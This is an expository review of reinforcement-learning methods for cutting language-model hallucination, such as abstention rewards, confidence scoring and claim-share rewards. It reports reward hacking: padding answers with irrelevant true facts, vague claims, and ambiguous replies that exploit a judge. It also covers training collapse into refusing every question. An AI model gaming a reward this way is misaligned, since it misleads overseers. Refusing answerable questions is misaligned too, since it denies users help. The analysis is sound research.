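On most tests of general capability, the trained model scored within a point of the original. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Its score on school mathematics rose from 72.3 to 73.0. Gemini chose the trained model's answers in 508 of 999 comparisons.

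Some of these tests may be too insensitive to detect harm. The original model scored only 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems, although Google reports 84%. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting and answer extraction may explain such gaps. Whatever the cause, the model failed most of the problems it can reportedly solve, so its score on this test is weak evidence of whether training damaged its mathematical ability. Prasad and colleagues also did not test coding.

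### Whether the model learns to satisfy the probe

A common objection to training against a probe is that the model will learn to get good scores instead of making fewer errors. It could change its activations so that the probe classifies false claims as true, which would also make the probe useless for monitoring the model after training.

Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes run on a frozen copy of the starting model. The trained model can change the copy's activations only by writing different text, so hiding its own activations doesn't increase its reward. After training, they also tested the probes on the trained model's activations. Choosing among 32 responses resolved 55% of correctly flagged claims with either model's activations. They concede that longer training might change this.

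The reply answers the concern about hidden activations well, at least for a run of this length. But freezing the copy doesn't stop the model from finding wording that the probe scores too highly. The best evidence that this didn't happen is that Gemini, using web search, also accepted more of the responses as training went on. However, the probes learned from Gemini's grades, so they could score the same wording too highly as Gemini does, and the evaluation wouldn't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out.

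But the reward also taught the model to give up true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake, because keeping a flagged claim always earned 0. The original model kept 29% to 44% of such claims, depending on the run, while the trained model kept almost none. It gave up about one true claim per answer, and the 58% figure already counts each of these as a new error. Rewarding the model for keeping true claims might fix this, but the reward probes learned only from corrections and retractions of false claims, so the developers would need another way to recognise when the model was right to keep a claim.

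## Rewards that give credit for "I don't know"

A developer can also teach abstention without a probe by changing the reward for each kind of answer. Suppose a model being trained with GRPO samples eight answers to a question about a chemist's birthplace. Two are correct, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The table shows the advantage of each kind of answer under two reward schemes.

| Reward for correct, wrong, abstaining | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
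|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1, −1, 0 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

When the reward is accuracy, training discourages abstentions as strongly as wrong answers. If the reward instead subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the group's mean reward is −0.25, so an abstention that earns 0 is better than average and becomes more likely.

When a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two abstentions, an accuracy reward gives them all 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the second scheme, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers get −0.58, so the model learns to abstain.

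The second scheme, known as a ternary reward, doesn't always favour abstention. In a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is −0.30. The advantage becomes positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which matches the 50% threshold implied by a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the ternary reward on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained both on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and used a larger Llama model to judge the answers. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, so the models sometimes abstained even before training.

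For comparison, they also trained models with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else. This gives the same advantages as rewarding correct answers with 1 and everything else with 0, because GRPO's formula removes any shift or change of scale in the rewards. The table shows the percentages of CRAG questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. The last figure in each cell is calculated from the other two.

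| Training | Llama, from memory | Qwen, from memory | Llama, with web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 |
| R-Tuning (supervised abstention) | 25.8 / 39.5 / 34.7 | 14.5 / 21.9 / 63.6 | 48.4 / 33.1 / 18.5 |
| Accuracy reward | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 |
| Ternary reward (TruthRL) | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |

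The paper's headline result, a fall in errors from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from the test with web pages, where some errors may be intrinsic hallucinations. When Llama answered from memory, its errors fell by 28 percentage points and its correct answers by only 1.4 points. Qwen's correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

The loss in correct answers is larger when TruthRL is compared with a model trained for accuracy. When Llama answered from memory, the accuracy reward produced four more correct answers per 100 questions than TruthRL did, but also 41 more wrong ones. Only about 9% of those extra answers were right, so TruthRL mostly removed wrong guesses.

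The effect carried over to other question sets. When Llama worked from memory, its average error rate across CRAG and three sets that the models hadn't trained on fell from 53% to 21%, and its rate of correct answers fell from 32% to 31%. On school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, whereas the R-Tuning model declined to answer 91% of the problems.

Methods that fix the training data in advance did worse. DPO on fixed pairs of answers left Llama's error rate on CRAG with web pages at 43.7%. Collecting new pairs from the updated model lowered it to 29.5% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%. Wei and colleagues also sampled 256 answers to each training question beforehand and rewarded abstention on those the model never got right. Adding this to the ternary reward made the results slightly worse, probably because the labels became outdated as the model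 changed.

The method also depends on a good judge. When a simple rule replaced the judging model, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. Such a rule rejects many correct answers because their wording differs from the reference. This makes answering riskier than it should be, so the model learns to say "I don't know", which is always safe.

### Collapse into constant abstention

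If all eight sampled answers are "I don't know", they all earn a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0. The reward then does not train the model to start answering again.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *KARL* when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon declined every question. They attribute this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were most of the groups that affect how often the model abstains.

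In groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO reinforces abstaining just as strongly when the reward for it is slightly lower, because it divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. With six wrong answers at −1 and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 whether it earns 0 or −0.9. A lower reward matters only in groups that also contain correct answers.

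The KL penalty might seem to protect against collapse, since it pulls the model back towards a starting model that answered most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that this pull can disappear along with the reward signal. In their analysis, a number $v$ controls whether the model answers, and the probability of answering is $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$. If the model would be right with probability $q$ and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the slope of the training objective is

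$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\Big[\,q-L(1-q)-\beta\,(v-v_0)\Big],$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$. The term with $\beta$ is the pull of the KL penalty. The factor in front applies to both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times.

The total penalty for abstaining is also small. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, declining every question produces a divergence of $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. With $\beta=0.001$, that reduces the objective by about 0.002.

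For a single question that is worth answering, the slope is still positive, so the model would eventually recover. The collapse that Che and colleagues describe needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold that the penalty implies.
- The questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers, and these parameters read a signal with a limited range. Pushing the model to decline hard questions then also makes it decline easy ones.
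- Abstaining is something the model can choose during training.

In their analysis, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For example, a model with a separate $v$ for each question learns to answer almost exactly the questions above the threshold.

If all three hold, the average loss per question shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. This is the "collapse law" (the exact result has logarithmic corrections and covers a limited period). On a chart of the training reward, the collapse looks like steady progress from a negative score towards zero, so a developer has to track the share of questions answered to notice it.

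GRPO causes a further problem once answers become rare. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A nine-point penalty, meant to make the model answer only above 90% confidence, then has the same effect as a one-point penalty, meant for a 50% threshold. Some developers discard groups with identical rewards and sample replacements, but Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the reward's expected effect on training per sampled answer.

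They tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions that met the first condition. The model had to begin each response with either an answer token or a refusal token. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right.

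In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. The signal from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered, to an average probability of answering of 0.65.

This experiment shows that the collapse can happen, but its design made collapse likely. The researchers chose the mixture of questions to cause it, and real models express refusals in many ways, not with one designated token. TruthRL didn't collapse, which Che and colleagues attribute partly to web pages making it worthwhile to answer. The figures support this for Llama, which got more CRAG questions right than wrong when it had web pages. But from memory, the accuracy-trained Llama got only 43% right,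 so answering everything would have lost points, and the TruthRL model still answered 55% of the questions. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, collapse can't be predicted from the first condition alone.

### How much an abstention should earn

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied $r$ for two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know". The cells show the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

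| Abstention reward $r$ | Implied threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 47% right and Qwen 68%. Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% once the threshold rose above its accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was higher than every threshold in the table, and it never completely stopped answering. We would expect this pattern from the collapse law's first condition, although Jha and colleagues weren't testing that theory. They used only about 100 test questions, so each percentage could be off by as much as 10 points.

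The same reward can therefore work well for one model and ruin another. A developer could reduce this risk by first measuring the model's accuracy on the training questions, then choosing a reward with a threshold below that accuracy.

A model can also get stuck never abstaining, because training then has no abstentions to reward. Granite declined to answer only 0.03% of a set of hard mathematics problems before training. After training with $r=-0.25$, it declined none, though its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

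Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, so that the model would sometimes abstain during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning with $r=-0.5$, it got 35% of the mathematics problems right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halved the original error rate and lowered accuracy by about 10 points. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, the model got 31 fewer problems right per 100 and only 8 fewer wrong. The random labels may partly explain this, since they train a model to abstain whether or not it can answer correctly.

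Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward, using Llama on CRAG with web pages:

| Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best because it gives the highest score for correct answers minus wrong ones. But this score also counts abstentions as 0, so it favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 compared with 49.2.

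### Estimating the knowledge boundary from the group

GRPO already samples several answers to each question, so a developer can use them to estimate whether the question is inside the model's knowledge boundary. Unlike labels made before training, this estimate changes as the model learns.

Gao and colleagues propose KARL, in which rewards depend on whether any of the eight answers is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the example with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, this gives the same advantages as rewarding accuracy. The model learns abstention only from groups with no correct answer.

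Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use an accuracy reward, and groups with no correct answer have no effect under that reward. This lets the model improve its answers before the pressure to abstain becomes strong. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward.

The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers on Natural Questions when the models answer from memory. Gao and colleagues trained the ternary-reward models themselves, following TruthRL.

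| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Accuracy reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Training with KARL reduced Llama's errors by 38.6 percentage points, and the model gave more correct answers than the untrained version. The ternary reward reduced errors further but also led to the loss of some correct answers.

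Gao and colleagues base their claim that KARL offers a better trade-off on an existing reliability score that heavily penalises frequent abstention. If the score is instead correct answers minus $L$ times wrong ones, KARL beats the ternary reward for Llama only when $L$ is below 1.5, and for Qwen only when $L$ is below about 0.75. On these questions, KARL mostly made the models less cautious. The case for KARL is stronger on biomedical questions that weren't in the training data, where Llama got 58% right and 10% wrong with KARL, compared with 39% and 4% with the ternary reward. KARL therefore scores better there for any $L$ up to about 3.4.

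KARL is less cautious partly because it counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly at least once in eight attempts. A model that gets a question right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. When it does, training discourages abstention on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

The estimate can also be too pessimistic. If the model would be right 30% of the time but attempts an answer in only two of its eight responses, both attempts fail about half the time, and the question counts as unknown. Smaller groups make this worse. With four responses per group, Llama's correct answers fell to 32% and its abstentions rose to 57%.

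The second stage can reinforce abstention only if the model still abstains sometimes after the first. When Gao and colleagues used only the accuracy reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

In their tests, KARL also did less damage to general capability than the ternary reward. On the BBH reasoning tasks, the ternary reward reduced Llama's accuracy from 64% to 53% because the model declined 28% of the questions. With KARL, accuracy was 63%. TruthRL's good result on school mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee that a ternary reward leaves other reasoning skills intact.

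When a single language model judged whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, the model in training also learned to exploit this judge by writing ambiguous responses. For example, "I don't know, but perhaps Lyon" could count as correct if the answer was Lyon and as an abstention otherwise. Gao and colleagues therefore search for refusal phrases first and send only the remaining responses to the judge.

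*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward but then adjusts the advantage of abstaining. It adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. In the example with two correct and four wrong answers, this raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.63.

This adjustment always has the same sign as the original advantage, so it strengthens the existing update without changing the 50% threshold. It also has no effect on a group made up entirely of abstentions. The measured effect was correspondingly small. In a single training run, TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost identical accuracy. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best abstention score in five of six categories, but the detailed discussion names only one such category for Llama and two for Qwen.

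*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention only if none of 16 sampled answers is correct. It also has the model assess its own reasoning before giving a final answer, and rewards accurate assessments. With REIN, Qwen2.5 7B answered 91% of the questions in StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, and got 76% of those right. With TruthRL, it answered 93% and got 68% right.

Huang and colleagues report that REIN reduces hallucination by 58% to 72%, counting only wrong answers that the model had rated as reliable. They tested it on mathematics and commonsense reasoning, not on recall of obscure facts.

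### Rewards for stated confidence

Che and colleagues propose fixing the collapse by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a probability $c$ that its answer is correct. When people use the model, software withholds any answer with $c$ below a chosen threshold.

For this to work, the reward must make an honest probability the best one to report. The Brier score does this by penalising the squared difference between $c$ and the outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being correct is $q$, the average penalty is

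$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=q(1-q)+(c-q)^2 .$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c=q$. For an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 40%, 0.40 for reporting 0%, and 0.49 for reporting 90%.

Using the plain difference instead of its square would not work. The average penalty for the same answer would be $0.4+0.2c$, which is lowest at $c=0$. The model would learn to report 0% for every answer with less than an even chance of being right and 100% for the rest. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the honest probability gives the best average result. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is another strictly proper score. It penalizes confident errors more heavily, with a penalty of 4.6 for a wrong answer given 99% confidence, compared with 0.98 for the Brier score.

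A strictly proper score alone is a poor reward, because it doesn't require correct answers. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% gets a perfect Brier score, while one that honestly reports a 30% chance loses 0.21 on average. RLCR, a method by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), therefore adds a point for a correct answer:

$$r=Y-(c-Y)^2 .$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $q-q(1-q)=q^2$, so it gains both by being right more often and by reporting its confidence accurately. Wei and colleagues describe RLCR as effective for calibration, but note that it doesn't teach a model to decline to answer.

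Che and colleagues point out that when the model reports 0% confidence, this formula gives a correct answer $1-1=0$, the same reward as a wrong one. In general, a correct answer earns $2c$ more than a wrong one, so at 5% confidence the difference is only 0.1. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. GRPO should reduce this problem in practice, because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which enlarges small differences. But this doesn't help if every answer in a group reports exactly 0%, because all the rewards are then equal.

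With twice the weight on correctness, Qwen2.5 1.5B didn't collapse. Its reported confidence passed the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

These results support the claim that the repair avoids collapse, but they don't show that the model learned to give lower confidence to answers that were more likely to be wrong. If all the figures describe the same questions, a model that reported 69% confidence every time would have a penalty of 0.21. The same calculation applies to the larger model, which reached 94% accuracy and a penalty of 0.05. The confidence also came from a simple probe on the model's internal state, so the experiments didn't test the probabilities a model states in words, which RLCR is designed to improve.

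The choice between a ternary reward and a stated probability depends partly on how people will use the model. A ternary reward trains one threshold into the model, and changing it requires retraining. If TruthRL works as intended, a model that has a 60% chance of being right will answer whether the question is about pub trivia or a drug dose. With a stated probability, the same model could answer the trivia question and withhold the dose.

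Pan and colleagues cite an intermediate method by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which the user specifies a risk level $t$ and an abstention earns $2t-1$ during training. This makes $t$ the confidence threshold for answering, so one model can learn to follow several thresholds.

A stated probability is useful only if it stays calibrated on new subjects, and the model that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia did not stay calibrated. An underconfident model would withhold correct answers, and an overconfident one would let wrong answers past the cut-off.

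Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates if it answers every question. This is true if users see every answer, but not if software withholds the low-confidence ones. Without such software, "I don't know" is easier for users to understand than a false birthplace labeled "10% confidence".

Both methods also need answers that are simply right or wrong. If two of the 30 claims in a biography were false, a reader couldn't tell from a single probability which claims to doubt, and declining to write the biography would discard 28 true claims.

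## Rewards for the share of claims that check out

One way to reward long answers is to give partial credit for correct claims. Suppose a model writes four biographies of the same person, with 30 claims in each, and 24, 26, 27 and 28 of the claims are true. If only an error-free biography earns a reward, all four get 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. If the reward is instead the share of claims that evidence supports, their advantages are −1.52, −0.17, +0.51 and +1.18. Training then favours the most accurate biography, even though it contains two errors.

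Researchers first used this share to rank answers for preference optimisation, then as a reward in online reinforcement learning. But a model can raise the share in ways that make its answers worse, so later methods usually add other terms to the reward.

### Early work with ranked pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write biographies and answer medical questions. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people, scored them, and ran DPO on every pair whose scores differed. They compared two scoring methods. The first was FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. In the second, which needed no reference source, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group.

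The table shows the average numbers of true and false claims per answer for Llama 2.

| Training | Biographies, true / false | Medical answers, true / false |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| DPO, ranked by FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| DPO, ranked by the model's consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |

Ranking by FActScore increased true claims and reduced false ones. Ranking by consistency also reduced false claims but lost a few true ones, and on the older Llama 1 it slightly increased false claims in medical answers. Like semantic entropy, ranking by consistency can't detect an error that the model makes every time. When Tian and colleagues had people check Llama 1 biographies, accuracy rose from 58% after SFT to 85% after DPO with FActScore, so the gain was not just an artefact of the automatic score.

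Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that more accurate answers can be worse training examples. When Llama 2 7B wrote biographies from memory, 39% of its claims were supported, compared with 55% when it could retrieve documents. They then ran DPO with the retrieval-assisted biographies as preferred answers and the ones from memory as rejected. The supported share fell to 24%, and false claims rose from 22 per biography in the original model to 35. When both answers in each pair came from memory and were ranked by FActScore, the supported share rose to 42%. This fits the argument that imitating unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up, since the retrieval-assisted biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned.

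Lin and colleagues then applied this to general instructions with Llama 2 70B. They had a model identify the instructions that call for facts. For those, they used Llama 2's own answers for SFT and added DPO pairs ranked by factual accuracy to the usual pairs ranked by helpfulness. Compared with ordinary SFT and DPO, this raised the FActScore of biographies by 5.6 points, and on general instructions a judging model preferred the new model's answers 51.2% of the time.

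### How a model can exploit the score

Suppose someone asks who a little-known chemist was. The answers below show three ways to score higher than an honest attempt that gets seven of ten claims right.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specific claims about her life | 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Three trivial claims, such as that she was a chemist | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
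| The ten claims, with the three false ones made vague enough to be true | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The ten claims plus 20 true ones about chemistry in general | 27 | 3 | 0.90 |

The three-claim answer gets the maximum score but contains fewer than half as many true claims as the honest attempt. The padded answer scores 0.90 even though it still contains all three errors.

A vaguer claim is sometimes better. If the model can't reliably give the chemist's birth date, "born in the early twentieth century" is better than a false date. Vagueness becomes an exploit when the model could give the correct date but leaves it out. The score allows this because it gives a vague true claim as much credit as a precise one.

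The incentive to write less follows from the arithmetic. If $s$ of an answer's $n$ claims have support, adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected share only if

$$\frac{s+p}{n+1}>\frac{s}{n},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{s}{n}.$$

When the reward is the share of claims that are true, adding a claim that is 85% likely to be true lowers the expected reward of an answer that is 90% true. The more accurate the answer already is, the more certain a new claim has to be to raise the reward. If the reward were instead the number of true claims minus the number of false ones, any claim more than 50% likely to be true would raise the expected reward, however accurate the answer already was, but padding would be rewarded even more.

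### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) encountered these problems when they used VeriScore for online reinforcement learning in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In their extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question.

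Their reward for a readable answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$ is

$$r=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,w ,$$

where $w$ is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one by the original model and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1. The middle term rewards detail, with each additional claim counting for less. The last term is meant to reward relevance and general quality. The judge is the original model itself, which writes its own answer and then compares the two.

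The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer with three claims, all true, scores 0.75, while one with 30 claims, all true, scores 0.97.

The original VeriScore was also too slow, taking about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, using 32 GPUs for the checking alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 prompts to reason before answering, then ran GRPO on about 4,000 more. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model.

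| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, share of supported claims only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, share and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, share and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
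| GRPO, all three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for both the share of supported claims and the amount of detail had the highest share of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The model had added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. Anyone judging by factuality scores alone would have chosen it as the best of the eight models.

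Adding a relevance term to the reward fixed most of this but slightly reduced accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' main result comes from a model rewarded for share and relevance, with no weight on detail. That model made 10.8 unsupported claims per answer, down from 22.1 originally, and made more supported ones.

They also report that rewarding factual accuracy alone made answers much shorter, but the table doesn't show this. When the share was the only reward, the model made more supported claims than before. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, although it gives the model little reason to add doubtful claims.

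The method raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 26% to 47%, which still left more than half unsupported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the results. They used VeriScore for both training and testing, but ran it on different underlying models. This reduces the risk that the trained model learned one checker's quirks but doesn't rule it out. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) has since used a VeriScore reward with detail and relevance terms as a baseline for its own method.

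### Offline pairs and online rewards

Offline pairs need checking only once, which takes much less work than checking new answers throughout training. An online reward can correct mistakes that appear during training, but it can also reinforce a new exploit as soon as one appears in the model's answers, as with the facts about immigration law.

Offline training can also make answers shorter, because the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be the shorter one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose answers were similar in length, as did Chen, Asai and colleagues.

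Online training explains only part of the gap between DPO, whose answers GPT-4o preferred 37.8% of the time, and the main GRPO model, at 54.4%. Answers in the DPO pairs were ranked only by their share of supported claims, while the GRPO reward also included relevance. GRPO rewarded only for that share is a fairer comparison, and GPT-4o preferred its answers 43.5% of the time. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from the relevance term. Online training still seems to have helped, since this version also made about four more supported claims per answer than the DPO model.

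Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, stay with offline pairs but correct their order. Ordinary preference data may favour a fluent statement that Sydney is Australia's capital over a plain "Canberra". GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer in an existing dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. They also changed the DPO loss for pairs with one answer of each kind to

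$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda)\big),$$

where $m$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer, $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Ordinary DPO has $\lambda=0$, and its updates weaken as $m$ grows. A large $\lambda$ keeps them strong for longer, so the model continues to learn from the difference in accuracy.

The method, F-DPO, reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers with noticeable errors from 42% to 8%, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 30%. Ordinary DPO made five of the seven tested models worse than before. Chaduvula and colleagues say that F-DPO improved all seven, but in their figures errors rose slightly for Gemma 2 2B, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

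GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model that learned to match its mistaken judgements would appear more accurate than it was. The human check by Tian and colleagues partly avoided this problem. GPT-4o-mini's grades did correlate well with human grades on a sample ($r=0.8$). The labels also cover whole answers, so a biography with one false claim may get the same label as one with ten.

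### Weighting claims and delaying the penalty

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical model from the company Baichuan, describes two ways a model can exploit a penalty based on the share of its claims that are false. It can dilute its errors with true but unhelpful statements, or become too conservative and write short answers. Baichuan's remedy has two parts.

The first changes how claims count. It groups claims with the same meaning, so that repeating a true statement in other words doesn't improve the score. Each remaining claim gets a weight $w$, the similarity between its embedding and that of the closest sentence in the answer. The penalty is the weighted share of claims that a search-based checker refutes or can't confirm.

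The second part makes the penalty depend on how good the answer is otherwise. A judging model checks the answer against a list of medical criteria and gives a task score $R_{\text{task}}$ between 0 and 1. With $h$ as the weighted share of flagged claims, the reward is

$$R=R_{\text{task}}-g\,h,\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(R_{\text{task}}-0.85)\big).$$

The factor $g$ is below 0.01 when the task score is 0.75, equals 0.5 at 0.85, and exceeds 0.99 at 0.95, so a model that still gives poor medical answers can improve them before errors in its claims substantially reduce its reward.

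Both parts have gaps. The weights are meant to reflect a claim's importance, but they measure how closely the claim matches some sentence in the answer. If an irrelevant sentence makes only one claim, that claim would match the sentence almost perfectly and get a high weight. Padding an answer with varied facts could therefore still dilute the penalty, and the medical criteria would have to discourage it.

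The second part can also give a worse answer a higher reward. If 20% of the weighted claims are flagged, an answer with a task score of 0.80 earns 0.785, but one with a score of 0.90 earns 0.715. This can happen whenever the flagged share is above 8%. In the version trained without the factual penalty, the checker refuted or couldn't confirm about 8.3% of claims, so the problem could have affected many answers early in training.

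The overall results are nevertheless good.

| Version of Baichuan-M3 | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Unconfirmed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With it | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

The model lost about one point on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while its refuted and unconfirmed claims fell by nearly half. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by about as much but lowered the HealthBench score far more.

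That comparison tested both parts of the remedy together, so it doesn't show whether the weights help. Baichuan ran all the tests itself, only on medical questions. It used much the same checking system as in training, though with fresh searches and a stronger model to extract claims. The main results omit the number of claims per answer, which would reveal dilution or shorter answers.

The checker used in training was less reliable than the one used in testing. Its small extraction model found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found. To save searches, the system also reused verdicts for claims with similar meanings. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that this could treat claims with slightly different drug doses as the same. A wrong dose could then receive the verdict for the right one. *FARCA* (2026) proposes using verdicts more cautiously. It scores each claim from −1 to 1 by how strongly the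 evidence supports or contradicts it, then gives the score more weight if the verdict depends on key sentences in that evidence.

### Separate rewards for short and long answers

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for declining, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for an unreadable one. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above 10%, compared with 50% under a ternary reward. Even so, Qwen3 4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 66% to 29%, while its correct answers rose from 34% to 45%. On SimpleQA, where it had answered only 2.7% of questions correctly, wrong answers fell from 71% to 13%.

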